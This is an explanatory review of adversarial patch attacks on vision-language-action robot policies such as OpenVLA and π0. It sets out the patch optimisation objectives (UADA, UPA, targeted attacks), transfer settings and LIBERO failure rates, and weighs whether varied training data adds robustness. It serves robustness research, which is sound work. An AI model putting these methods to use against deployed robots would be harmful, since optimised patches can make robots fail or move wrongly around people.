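# Adversarial patches against vision-language-action robot policies, and whether varied training data protects them

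## How camera images become robot movements, and how a patch interferes

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs a stream of small movement commands for a robot's arm and gripper. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from internet images and text, and train it further on recordings of people operating robots.

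An adversarial patch is a small image region optimised to make a model fail when the patch is in view. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), Wang, Han and colleagues placed such patches in the camera view of OpenVLA, a widely used open policy, and found that the robot stopped completing its tasks. Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspected that the policies had learned from too few kinds of robot and too few camera angles. If they are right, more varied training data should make the policies less vulnerable.

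### One control step

OpenVLA is the easiest policy to follow, because it has one camera and no memory. The paper that introduced it, *OpenVLA* (2024), describes a chain of three networks. First comes the visual encoder, the part of the policy that turns an image into lists of numbers (features) for the rest of the network. It takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into a grid and outputs one list of features for each cell. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the count as 256 lists per camera view, which means a grid of 16 by 16 cells, each 14 pixels wide. (The technical literature calls these cells "patches" as well. They have nothing to do with adversarial patches.)

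A small second network, the projector, converts each list into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, receives the 256 converted lists together with the instruction and outputs one action. An action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one to open or close it. The arm makes this small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a single fast graphics card.

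In each cycle, OpenVLA uses only the current camera image and the instruction, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes. It therefore cannot use earlier images of the table from before a patch came into view.

The policy learned all this by imitation. *π0.5* (2025) gives the general form of the training objective, which is to maximise the probability that the network assigns to a human demonstrator's action, given the images, the instruction and, in some policies, the robot's joint positions. This objective does not measure whether the task succeeds or specify what the robot should do after a wrong move.

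### Three kinds of action output

The policies in the patch experiments share this general plan and differ mostly at the output end.

OpenVLA outputs actions as tokens. Each of the seven numbers in an action falls into one of 256 bins, and the language model picks the bins one after another, as it would pick words. Wang and colleagues point out that moving to a neighbouring bin changes the command by only about 0.007, too little to matter, so a patch has to shift the choice by many bins to do harm.

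OpenVLA-OFT is Kim and colleagues' retrained version of OpenVLA. It predicts the numbers directly, without bins, and produces a chunk of successive actions in one pass. In their simulated tests, a chunk held eight actions, and the robot carried out all eight before the policy received another image.

π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, use flow matching: the policy starts from random noise and moves it in small steps along directions the network predicts, until the noise has become a chunk of actions. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, used ten such steps and chunks of 50 actions. Their slower arms carried out 16 of the 50, which took 0.8 seconds, before the policy looked again. π0.5 learns with action tokens in its first stage of training and produces its final movements by flow matching.

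These designs were still current in mid-2026, when *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) described recent VLA policies as mainly a vision-language model plus an action output, usually based on tokens, flow matching or the closely related method of diffusion.

The policies also differ in how many cameras they use. OpenVLA uses one fixed third-person camera that sees the scene and the arm. The best-performing version of OpenVLA-OFT adds a wrist camera near the gripper, and π0 takes two or three images depending on the robot. A patch that fills part of one camera's view may be absent from another's.

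### What a patch does to the image

Pasting a patch into an image is a simple operation:

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m \cdot \delta$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ contains the patch's pixel values, and $m$ is a mask that is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. The multiplication works pixel by pixel, so the patch completely replaces the part of the image it covers and leaves the rest unchanged. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) write the operation this way in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, randomly vary the patch's position, rotation and skew from one time step to the next.

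Older adversarial attacks on image models mostly made tiny changes to every pixel, which requires control over the camera's data. A patch changes only one region of the image but can change it by any amount, so an ordinary object in the scene could in principle carry it. This makes patches more worrying for robots.

A patch can do harm simply by covering something the robot needs to see. To account for this, experimenters run the same test with a patch of random noise, which measures how much damage any distracting square would do. They also choose where to place the patch. Wang and colleagues picked positions that hid neither the objects nor the robot. A result without a noise comparison is hard to interpret because part of the drop in performance may have nothing to do with the optimised pattern.

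The patches are small but easily visible. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a square patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of the area. A patch 50 pixels wide, the size Xu and colleagues used, covers about 5%, and one 64 pixels wide covers about 8%. Doubling the width quadruples the area, so two experiments with similar patch widths can differ a good deal in how much of the image the attacker controls.

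A 50-pixel patch covers about 5% of the picture and touches between 16 and 25 of the 256 cells in OpenVLA's grid, depending on how it lines up with them. It can still disrupt the whole policy because both the encoder and the language model use attention, an operation that lets the features of each cell or word take in information from the others. A few cells with extreme features can therefore change the features of cells the patch doesn't touch, and also the way the model relates the instruction to the scene.

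An attacker computes the pixels of $\delta$ with the same gradient method used to train the network, but adjusts the pixels while holding the network's weights fixed. The attacker chooses a score $J$ that is high when the policy goes wrong, such as the distance between its action and the correct one, or the distance between the encoder's features with and without the patch. The gradient of $J$ gives the direction in which a slight change to each pixel of the patch would raise the score. The attacker's program takes a small step in that direction and repeats.

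A pattern tuned to one picture would probably stop working as soon as the arm moved. So the optimisation averages over many recorded images and many random placements:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\left[\,J(x')\,\right]$$

In words, the attacker looks for the patch with the highest average score over images $x$ and placements $T$, where each placement sets the mask and the patch's orientation. Averaging lowers the score of any pattern that depends on a particular scene or corner of the frame. The result is a universal patch, which is meant to work across tasks, scenes and moments without being recomputed.

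### Why small errors build up

Each action a robot takes helps determine the next image its camera captures, so an error in one action can affect later ones. An image classifier's error on one photograph has no effect on the next. Wang and colleagues write that errors in one part of a robot's action "tend to propagate and magnify over time".

Suppose a patch shifts every command by 1 millimetre to the left. After 100 steps, if nothing corrects the drift, the gripper is 10 centimetres off target and misses the object. If the errors were the same size but pointed left or right at random, most would cancel, and the typical offset after 100 steps would be only about 1 centimetre. A patch that pushes consistently in one direction can therefore do far more harm than random noise that changes each action by the same amount.

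Normally, the policy can correct its drift because the camera images show that the gripper is off course. When a patch is in view, it also appears in the images the policy would use for this correction. Recovery also depends on what the policy has learned to do after a mistake. Black and colleagues observe that high-quality demonstrations rarely contain mistakes and so do not teach recovery, which is one reason they pretrain on lower-quality data too. Even without an attacker, policies differ in how they respond to mistakes. Kim and colleagues observed RDT-1B miss a bowl and keep pouring into empty space, while π0 tried again after a failed grasp.

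In a task of 200 actions, OpenVLA reads the camera 200 times, while OpenVLA-OFT, which predicts actions in chunks of eight, reads it only 25 times. Fewer decisions mean fewer chances to go wrong, and Kim and colleagues suggest that chunking helps for roughly this reason. But the robot must finish a bad chunk before it can correct course. It is hard to predict which effect is larger when the patch is in every image.

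### White-box, transfer and adaptive attacks

The choice of network that supplies the gradients matters a great deal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and gradients of the policy under attack, called the victim. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the patch on another policy whose gradients are available, called the surrogate, and then uses it on the victim.

Attacks within each category also differ. Wang and colleagues' attacks compute gradients through the entire policy, whereas Xu and colleagues' attack needs only the encoders' weights. Transfer attacks vary in how closely the surrogate resembles the victim. Lu and colleagues make patches on OpenVLA and use no information about the victim beyond its public name. However, one of their victims, OpenVLA-OFT, descends directly from OpenVLA. Another, π0, has a different underlying model and different training data, and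 they treat it as the harder test.

A successful white-box attack proves that a harmful patch exists for that policy. A failed transfer attack proves much less, because the victim might resist patches in general or might merely differ from the surrogate. This makes it hard to tell from failed transfers whether varied training data protects a policy. A policy trained on many more robots will have different weights from the surrogate, and a patch made for the surrogate may fail for that reason alone, even if a patch made for the policy itself would work.

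Testing a defence also requires an adaptive attack, which means optimising new patches against the defended policy. If developers train a policy to ignore a set of patches and then test it on patches from the same source, a good score could mean that the policy has become robust, or that it has learned to recognise a family of patterns. An adaptive attack helps to distinguish the two. Failing to find a harmful patch is still weaker evidence of robustness than finding one is of vulnerability, because the search may have got stuck.

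### Measuring the damage

The most common measure is the failure rate, the share of attempts in which the robot does not complete the task. It is easy to misread because robots also fail without a patch. A 60% failure rate with a patch suggests a large effect if the policy normally fails 5% of the time, but a small one if it normally fails 55% of the time.

Relative attack success deals with this by asking what share of the tasks solved without a patch are lost with it. If $S_0$ is the success rate without the patch and $S_1$ the rate with it, the measure is

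$$\frac{S_0 - S_1}{S_0}$$

If a policy solves 80% of its tasks normally but only 40% with a patch in view, it has lost 40 percentage points, and its relative loss is 40/80, or 50%. A second policy that falls from 50% to 15% loses fewer points (35) but has a larger relative loss (35/50, or 70%). Both calculations are correct, but a weak policy has fewer points to lose, so comparisons in points tend to make it look more robust. OpenVLA-OFT starts near 97% and OpenVLA near 76%, so the choice of measure can determine which looks more robust.

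Wang and colleagues added a measure of error for single actions, the normalised action discrepancy. For each component of the action, it divides the gap between the policy's output and the correct value by the largest gap possible within the permitted range, then averages over the components of interest. Say a component can run from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2. The worst possible output is −1, a gap of 1.2. If the patch makes the policy output −0.4, the gap is 0.6 and the discrepancy is 50%.

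This measure shows how strongly a patch affects each movement without running a whole task, but it doesn't account for direction. In the earlier example, the steady 1-millimetre drift and the random 1-millimetre jitter have the same discrepancy at every step, yet the drift ends about ten times as far off target. Failure rates from complete attempts are therefore better evidence of how a patch affects a robot's work.

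### The LIBERO benchmark

Most of those complete attempts take place in simulation, on a benchmark called LIBERO. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study how robots learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Patch researchers use four of its suites, with ten tasks each:

- Spatial: the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls, and only the location tells it which one to take.
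- Object: the robot picks up and places a different object in each task.
- Goal: the objects and their layout stay the same, and the instruction changes.
- Long: the tasks have several stages and mix objects, layouts and goals.

Each task comes with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the arm remotely. The simulator determines success by checking conditions such as whether the bowl is on the plate or the drawer is open. An attempt fails if it hasn't met the conditions by the step limit, so a robot that is too slow gets the same score as one that moves erratically.

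Researchers first pretrain a policy on a large mixed data set, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on the LIBERO demonstrations. OpenVLA has a separate fine-tuned version for each suite, while the π0 that Xu and colleagues tested is one model for all four. Without a patch, OpenVLA succeeds in 84.7% of attempts on Spatial, 88.4% on Object, 79.2% on Goal and 53.7% on Long, an average of 76.5%. Kim and colleagues report averages of 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT and 94.2% for π0.

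All of these attempts use the same simulated arm, a Franka Emika Panda, so LIBERO cannot measure how a patch affects a policy controlling an unfamiliar robot. Training on varied robots can affect the scores only through what the policy learned in pretraining and kept through fine-tuning.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Researchers usually run 50 rollouts for each of ten tasks, or 500 per suite and 2,000 for the whole benchmark. Xu and colleagues repeat the full set with three random seeds and average the results. Lu and colleagues run ten rollouts per task, or 100 per suite. The number of rollouts matters when effects are small. At a true success rate of 50%, chance can move the measured rate by about 4 points in either direction with 500 rollouts, and by about 10 points with 100. The measured rates of two equally good policies could easily differ by 10 points with 100 rollouts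 each.

These margins are still somewhat too narrow, because they are calculated as if all rollouts were independent, and rollouts of the same task resemble one another. In Wang and colleagues' tests without a patch, OpenVLA's failure rate on Spatial averaged 15.3%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points between the ten tasks, so one or two difficult tasks can shift the score of a whole suite.

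## The robots and cameras in the training data, and what variety does against ordinary changes

OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 were not all trained on data from the same robots or cameras, so comparing them might test Wang and colleagues' suspicion about narrow training data. But a long list of data sets can be less varied than it looks, and fine-tuning on LIBERO may undo some of what the models learned from the wider data.

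### What each policy learned from

Open X-Embodiment pools recordings from many robotics laboratories. *OpenVLA* reports that it has more than 70 data sets and over 2 million trajectories, each a recording of one attempt at a task. Black and colleagues count 22 robots in it. OpenVLA's developers kept only data sets that recorded a single arm and included third-person camera footage, and ended up with 970,000 trajectories.

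Of the 27 data sets in the training mixture, three (Bridge, Fractal and Kuka) supplied 39% of the mixture, and ten supplied less than 1% each. DROID, a newer and more varied data set, started with a 10% share. The model's accuracy at predicting DROID's actions stayed low, so the developers dropped DROID for the last third of training. They suspected that fitting such varied data would take a larger share of the mixture or a larger model.

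OpenVLA-OFT did not learn from more robots than OpenVLA, because Kim and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning. They added the wrist camera and the joint positions at that stage.

π0 had much more data. Physical Intelligence used over 10,000 hours of recordings, mostly its own, covering seven robot configurations and 68 tasks. About 88% of the company's own time steps come from two-armed robots. The training weights reduce such imbalances: a combination of robot and task with 100 times as much data as another counts only about seven times as much. Open data sets, including Open X-Embodiment, make up 9.1% of the mixture.

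For π0.5, the company added about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes, recordings of lighter fixed arms in a wider range of homes, and images from the web. In the first training stage, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework.

| Policy | Robots in pretraining | Amount of robot data | Cameras in pretraining | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
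| OpenVLA | Single arms selected from Open X-Embodiment (22 robots in the full pool) | 970,000 trajectories | One third-person camera | Internet images and text, through the underlying vision-language model |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Same as OpenVLA | Same as OpenVLA | Same; wrist camera added in fine-tuning | Same as OpenVLA |
| π0 | Seven configurations with one or two arms, some mobile, plus open data sets | Over 10,000 hours | Two or three on the company's robots, including wrist cameras; usually one or two in the open data | Internet images and text, through the underlying model |
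| π0.5 | Two mobile platforms, fixed arms in homes, several laboratory robots, Open X-Embodiment | About 400 hours from mobile robots, plus the other robots' data | Four on the mobile robots: forward, backward and two wrist cameras | Web images with captions, questions and object locations; descriptions of subtasks; spoken instructions |

There is good evidence that training on varied data helps robots with ordinary tasks. OpenVLA's developers trained a second version on Bridge alone and ran both versions on eight tasks with the Bridge robot, with ten attempts at each task. The objects, positions and backgrounds differed somewhat from those in the training recordings. The version trained on the full mixture scored 76.3%, and the Bridge-only version scored 45.6%. The Bridge-only version was also trained on far fewer recordings, so some of the gap may come from the amount of data rather than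 its variety.

*π0.5* gives a cleaner comparison, with mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations and the same number of examples each time. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as one trained on the test homes themselves. The added locations varied the scenes, but the types of robot and the camera mounts stayed the same. Leaving out data from other robots hurt performance too, but it also removed those robots' tasks and surroundings.

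Training on data from more robots can also make a policy worse. Black and colleagues trained one version of OpenVLA on their whole data mixture and another on data from a single arm, the UR5e. The UR5e-only version did better on UR5e tasks. They attribute OpenVLA's difficulties with the mixture to its design, which does not support action chunks or fast control.

### How a large mixture can still be narrow

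Suppose all of one laboratory's videos show its robot picking up cups, filmed from the left, and all of another's show its robot opening drawers, filmed from the right. The combined data vary in robot, viewpoint and task, but a policy could tell which task to do from the camera angle alone and match the demonstrators without using the instruction. This is called shortcut learning, in which a policy relies on a feature that predicts the right action in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

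Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, looked for the conditions that produce shortcuts in 27 data sets from Open X-Embodiment. They took the first image of each recording, converted it to features with DINOv2 and SigLIP (the two networks that make up OpenVLA's visual encoder), and measured how spread out the features were:

$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{a,b}\left[e^{-t\,\|a-b\|^2}\right]}$$

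Here $a$ and $b$ are the features of two images drawn at random from the same data set, and $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. The score is 1 if all images are identical and grows as they spread apart. The robot data sets all scored far below common image data sets, and even DROID was lower by several orders of magnitude. The robot data sets also hardly overlapped with one another, whereas the image data sets overlapped heavily.

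Xing and colleagues then worked out how strongly the viewpoint and the task are linked when two equally large data sets share neither. Within each data set, they assume, viewpoint and task are independent. Their measure is normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the viewpoint reveals nothing about the task and 1 when it reveals everything:

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

$C$ is the total variety, in bits, of tasks and viewpoints within the two data sets. If each laboratory has one viewpoint and one task, $C$ is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, each of the four terms contributes 2 bits, so $C$ is 8 and the link falls to one third.

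In this calculation, though, the viewpoint still identifies the laboratory that made the recording. Extra variety inside each data set only makes that clue a smaller part of the total. The clue disappears only if the data sets overlap, for instance by showing the same tasks from the same viewpoints. Xing and colleagues prove a second bound that reaches zero when the overlap is complete.

One experiment on LIBERO's Spatial suite paired one range of camera viewpoints with one set of object positions in the training data, and a second range with a second set, then swapped the pairings at test time. When each range was narrow or the two ranges were far apart, the policies followed the camera angle and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together reduced the problem for all three policies tested, including a pretrained π0.

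In another test, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave every task its own viewpoint. MiniVLA, a small relative of OpenVLA, then failed every attempt when a task was paired with an unfamiliar viewpoint. So adding cameras can make a policy worse if each new camera is paired with its own task. Adding robots carries the same risk, because a new robot's data set usually comes with its own room, camera positions and tasks.

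### One arm and a fixed camera

Fine-tuning on LIBERO narrows the data much further. OpenVLA's developers removed demonstrations that failed when replayed, which left between 379 and 454 per suite. All of them show the same arm from a fixed third-person camera. OpenVLA-OFT also uses a wrist camera, whose view changes as the arm moves, but it is always mounted in the same place on the arm.

With a fixed camera, a given spot in the image always corresponds to the same line of sight into the scene, so a policy can learn to tie movements directly to image positions. That would fail if someone moved the camera, but training on fixed-camera demonstrations doesn't penalize the policy for losing what it learned about other viewpoints. The fine-tuning method may preserve some of that learning. OpenVLA used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions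 to them, but these additions can still change the policy's behaviour a great deal.

When Kim and colleagues skipped the robot pretraining and fine-tuned the underlying vision-language model directly, average success on LIBERO fell by only 5.2 points. A policy can therefore do well on this standard benchmark without the 970,000 pretraining trajectories.

Xing and colleagues found that fine-tuning produced a shortcut on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 with one object filmed from one camera and another object filmed from a second camera, then swapped the cameras. The policy succeeded in 20% of attempts and often went for the object it had seen from that camera during fine-tuning, whatever the instruction. Its 10,000 hours of varied pretraining had not prevented this. Adding demonstrations with a third object filmed from both cameras raised success to 75%. Adding artificial images of each scene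 from the other camera's position instead raised it to 55%.

### Moved cameras, changed lights and noise

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies fine-tuned on LIBERO against seven kinds of ordinary change: camera, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. The camera changes apply only to the third-person camera. They move it up to twice as far away, shift it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turn it by 2 to 10 degrees. Here are the success rates, in per cent, for the policies most relevant to the patch experiments, including π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as compressed tokens.

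| Policy | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, third-person camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 51.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with wrist camera | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 76.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 75.8 |

Fei and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that training on diverse data, as with π0 and π0-FAST, consistently makes policies more robust. OpenVLA-OFT had narrower pretraining, yet it beats π0 on six of the seven kinds of change and loses only on image noise, by 2.7 points. π0 does far better than OpenVLA on most of the seven, but it also has a wrist camera and produces actions differently.

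The three policies that start from OpenVLA's pretraining are more informative, because they share the same pretraining data. Their success rates with a moved camera range from 1.1% to 59.7%. The new fine-tuning recipe accounts for about 16 points of that difference, and the wrist camera and joint positions together account for about 43 more. π0 and π0-FAST are also about 50 points apart. Differences this large between closely related policies could easily hide an effect of data diversity.

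To see how much the wrist camera contributes, Fei and colleagues replaced the third-person image with a black frame. Policies that still had a wrist view succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. With both views black, success fell nearly to zero. A wrist camera may also help against patches, which is one possible explanation for π0's results in the patch experiments.

The tests also showed signs of shortcuts. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry on with the original task.

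Varied data help much more clearly when they are added during fine-tuning. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful trajectories under varied conditions and continued training OpenVLA-OFT on them. With a moved camera, the resulting policy succeeded 92.8% of the time, 37.2 points above a comparable policy trained without the extra data. With a changed starting pose, it gained 8.6 points but still succeeded only 30.3% of the time. The same automated process produced the training data and the test conditions, so the camera result is weaker evidence about kinds of change that the process does not produce.

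*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports a similar jump for a different policy. Success under LIBERO-Plus camera changes was 16.8% after fine-tuning on the standard camera alone and 74.7% after fine-tuning on mixed camera data. However, the mixed data lowered success with the standard camera from 91.1% to 78.7%. Training on pairs of images that showed the same moment from two cameras avoided that drop and did slightly better on the moved cameras (79.8%). Adding a training term that encouraged the same action for both images raised success on the moved cameras to 87.2%. As in the shortcut experiments, the results depended on whether different cameras showed the same situations.

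The best policies now cope with most of these ordinary changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across all of LIBERO-Plus for its own method and 85.7% for π0.5, the strongest policy it compares against. The new method does not use the large-scale robot pretraining behind several of its competitors, so wide robot data cannot be the only way to achieve this kind of robustness. It handles moved cameras less well, succeeding in 60.9% of attempts, 14.9 points behind the best competitor.

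### Random changes and the worst case

A LIBERO-Plus score is an average over many changes that nobody chose for their effect on the policy. An attacker chooses. Let $f(s, \delta)$ be the chance that a policy fails in scene $s$ with the patch $\delta$ in view. Testing with random patches measures

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[f(s,\delta)\right]$$

while an attacker who wants a universal patch looks for

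$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[f(s,\delta)\right]$$

Both expressions average over scenes, but the first also averages over patches, while the second uses the most harmful patch. The maximum is never lower than the average and can be much higher. Suppose ten of 1,000 possible patches always cause failure and the other 990 cause it 5% of the time. The average failure rate is about 6%. If better training reduces the number of patches that always cause failure to five and cuts the failure rate for the rest to 1%, the average drops to about 1.5%, but an attacker who can find one of those five patches still succeeds every time.

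Harmful patterns can be extremely rare and still easy to find, because the attacker follows gradients instead of guessing. A square patch 50 pixels wide has 7,500 adjustable colour values. Suppose each value pushes the robot's action left or right by the same small amount. In a random pattern, most of the pushes cancel, and the total is typically about 87 times a single push (the square root of 7,500). In an optimised pattern, all the pushes go the same way, so the total is 7,500 times a single push. A real network is more complicated, so the exact ratio means little, but the example shows why a policy can withstand thousands of random patches and still fail against an optimised one.

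In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built LIBERO, compared random changes with changes found by a search program. They varied the rotation of objects in LIBERO, the lighting, and the position of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, on the table. They drew the random settings evenly from the allowed range. The search program tried ten settings at a time for 50 rounds, moving towards those that changed the robot's actions most or made it fail, and needed no access to the policy's weights. UniVLA, the third policy below, learned partly from videos without recorded robot actions. The figures are average failure rates in per cent.

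| Policy | No change | Picture, random position | Picture, searched position | Objects, random rotation | Objects, searched rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 33.0 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 21.0 | 56.0 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| UniVLA | 7.3 | 14.3 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 88.0 |
| π0.5 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 86.0 |

π0.5 fails least often under random rotations, but under searched rotations it does worse than OpenVLA and far worse than OpenVLA-OFT. UniVLA handles a randomly placed picture better than OpenVLA-OFT does, and a deliberately placed one worse. The order does not always change: π0.5 has the lowest failure rate for pictures in both conditions, and for lighting too (5% random, 12% searched). Average robustness is some guide to the worst case, but not one to rely on.

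The rotation figures call for some caution because the search could turn objects to any orientation, and a bowl on its side may be hard to grasp however well the policy sees it. The picture results don't have this problem, since the picture is part of the table's surface and covers none of the objects.

The damaging settings were also rare. When Liu and colleagues spread the search results for π0.5 over a range ten times as wide, failures on the Spatial suite fell from 98% to 18% for rotations and from 75% to 17% for pictures. Random settings produced the same 18% and 17% failure rates.

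In these tests, the search could change only the picture's two coordinates on the table. An attacker who optimises a patch's pixels can change thousands of values, so the gap between random and optimised patches could well be larger than the one Liu and colleagues found.

Varied data might still help against patches. A policy that has seen the same tasks from many cameras can rely less on any one part of the image, which would leave an attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit. A patch might then need to be larger, or might work in fewer scenes. But recordings from more robots and cameras contain no optimised patterns, so the training objective does not directly penalise a strong reaction to such patterns. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger, and measuring success rates under ordinary changes is not enough.

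Training on the harmful cases addresses the worst case more directly. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on the settings their search found. Its failure rate fell from 45.5% to 24.3% under searched picture positions and from 85.8% to 56.8% under searched rotations. Its failure rate without any changes rose only from 4% to 5%.

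## The first patches against OpenVLA and the proposal to train on more robots

The idea that more varied training data could protect robots from patches comes from a study that Wang and colleagues posted in 2024 and published at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2025. Xu and colleagues describe it as the first systematic study of patch attacks on VLA policies. Wang and colleagues designed three attacks on OpenVLA and tested them in simulation and on a real arm.

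### Why a slightly wrong action does little harm

Researchers developed the first adversarial patches to fool image classifiers. The attacker lowers the probability of the correct label, and any wrong label counts as a success. OpenVLA also picks from labels, 256 bins for each of the seven numbers in an action, so the same attack runs on it without changes. But its bins are ordered, and neighbouring bins stand for almost the same value.

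*OpenVLA* divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions into equal bins. If the correct value is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, a patch that shifts the output by one bin changes it to about 0.208. That counts as a success for a classifier-style attack, but the gripper moves almost exactly as it would have anyway. Pushing the command to −1 requires a shift of about 150 bins.

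Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, does not measure this distance. It depends only on the probability of the correct bin, so a shift to the next bin can produce as high a loss as a shift to the far end of the range.

### Three objectives

The untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) rewards distance directly. Its aim can be written with the normalised action discrepancy, the measure of single-action error introduced earlier:

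$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{|\hat{a}_i(x')-a_i|}{\max(a_i-a_{\min},\;a_{\max}-a_i)}\right]$$

Here $\hat{a}_i(x')$ is the policy's output for component $i$ of the action when the patch is in view, $a_i$ is the correct value, and $I$ is the set of components under attack. Wang and colleagues attacked either the first component alone, which moves the gripper along one axis, or the first three, which together move it in any direction.

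The chosen bin changes in jumps as the pixels change, so it has no useful gradient. An attacker can instead use the average of all 256 bin values, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them, because that average changes smoothly.

The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) tries to send the gripper in the wrong direction. It acts on the first three components together, with one term for the direction of the movement and another for its size. Direction has its own term because steady errors build up over a task. Wang and colleagues tried four weightings of the two terms. The best gave direction a weight of 0.8 and size 0.2, and caused failure in 93.4% of attempts on average. With the weights reversed, the rate was 86.5%.

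In the targeted manipulation attack (TMA), the attacker chooses the value that the policy should output. Cross-entropy works well for this, because now only one bin is right:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[H\big(F(x'),\,t\big)\right]$$

$F(x')$ is the policy's prediction, $t$ is the attacker's target, and $H$ is the cross-entropy between them. In most tests, the target was zero for one component, which stops the arm from moving along one axis or rotating about it.

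All three attacks used the same optimisation, which ran for 2,000 rounds with six images in each. Each round made 50 small updates to the patch's pixels, for a total of 100,000. Random rotations and skews during optimisation were meant to keep the patch effective from other angles. The finished patch covered 5% of the image.

Xu and colleagues point out that UADA and UPA both require access to all of the policy's weights, that UADA also relies on how OpenVLA encodes actions as tokens, and that UPA also relies on knowing which outputs move the arm. These requirements limit who could make a harmful patch, but they don't weaken the finding that such patches exist for OpenVLA.

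### Simulated robots

The simulated tests covered the four LIBERO suites, with 500 rollouts in each. OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of rollouts without a patch and in 28.3% with a patch of random noise. With a UADA patch, the failure rate reached 100%. The presence of a patch therefore explains only 4.8 points of the 76.5-point rise, and the optimised pattern explains the rest.

The study's 2024 version gives the percentage of failures in each suite. It mentions only ten trials per suite, so these figures are probably less precise than the later averages. The UADA and classifier-style patches in the table attacked the first three components.

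| Patch | Policy and images used to make it | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 |
| Classifier-style | OpenVLA fine-tuned on Long, LIBERO images | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| UADA | OpenVLA fine-tuned on Long, LIBERO images | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| UPA | OpenVLA fine-tuned on Long, LIBERO images | 100 | 83.4 | 93.4 | 96.7 |
| Classifier-style | Base OpenVLA, BridgeData V2 images | 78.1 | 46.7 | 52.4 | 56.7 |
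| UADA | Base OpenVLA, BridgeData V2 images | 85.9 | 49.5 | 32.1 | 60.5 |
| UPA | Base OpenVLA, BridgeData V2 images | 86.4 | 42.7 | 53.3 | 61.2 |

For the patches made on the Long version, only the Long column is a white-box result. The other three columns show transfer between closely related models, because OpenVLA's developers fine-tuned a separate copy of the same base model for each suite. UADA patches lost no effectiveness in these transfers.

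The classifier-style patches also caused failure every time, which suggests that the problem of neighbouring bins mattered less in practice than in theory. When they attacked only the first component, their average error was 14.1% of the largest possible error. For a correct value of 0.2, that would be an error of about 0.17, or 22 bins, so the optimisation had pushed the prediction well past the neighbouring bin without any reward for distance. UADA raised the average error to 18.1%, but the failure rate was already 100% and couldn't rise any further.

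These errors are also strikingly small. A patch that moves each command less than a fifth of the way to its worst value makes every attempt fail, as one would expect if the errors push in a consistent direction and accumulate.

TMA patches made on the Long version were nearly as damaging. Holding the first component at zero led to failure in 97.8% of attempts, averaged over the four suites. Holding the fourth at zero, which prevents rotation about one axis, led to failure in only 73.4%. Wang and colleagues examined a case in which the robot still picked up a bowl with the fourth component held at zero, and noted that the task needed no such rotation. The patch had still controlled the policy's output as intended, so a low failure rate can understate how easily a policy is manipulated.

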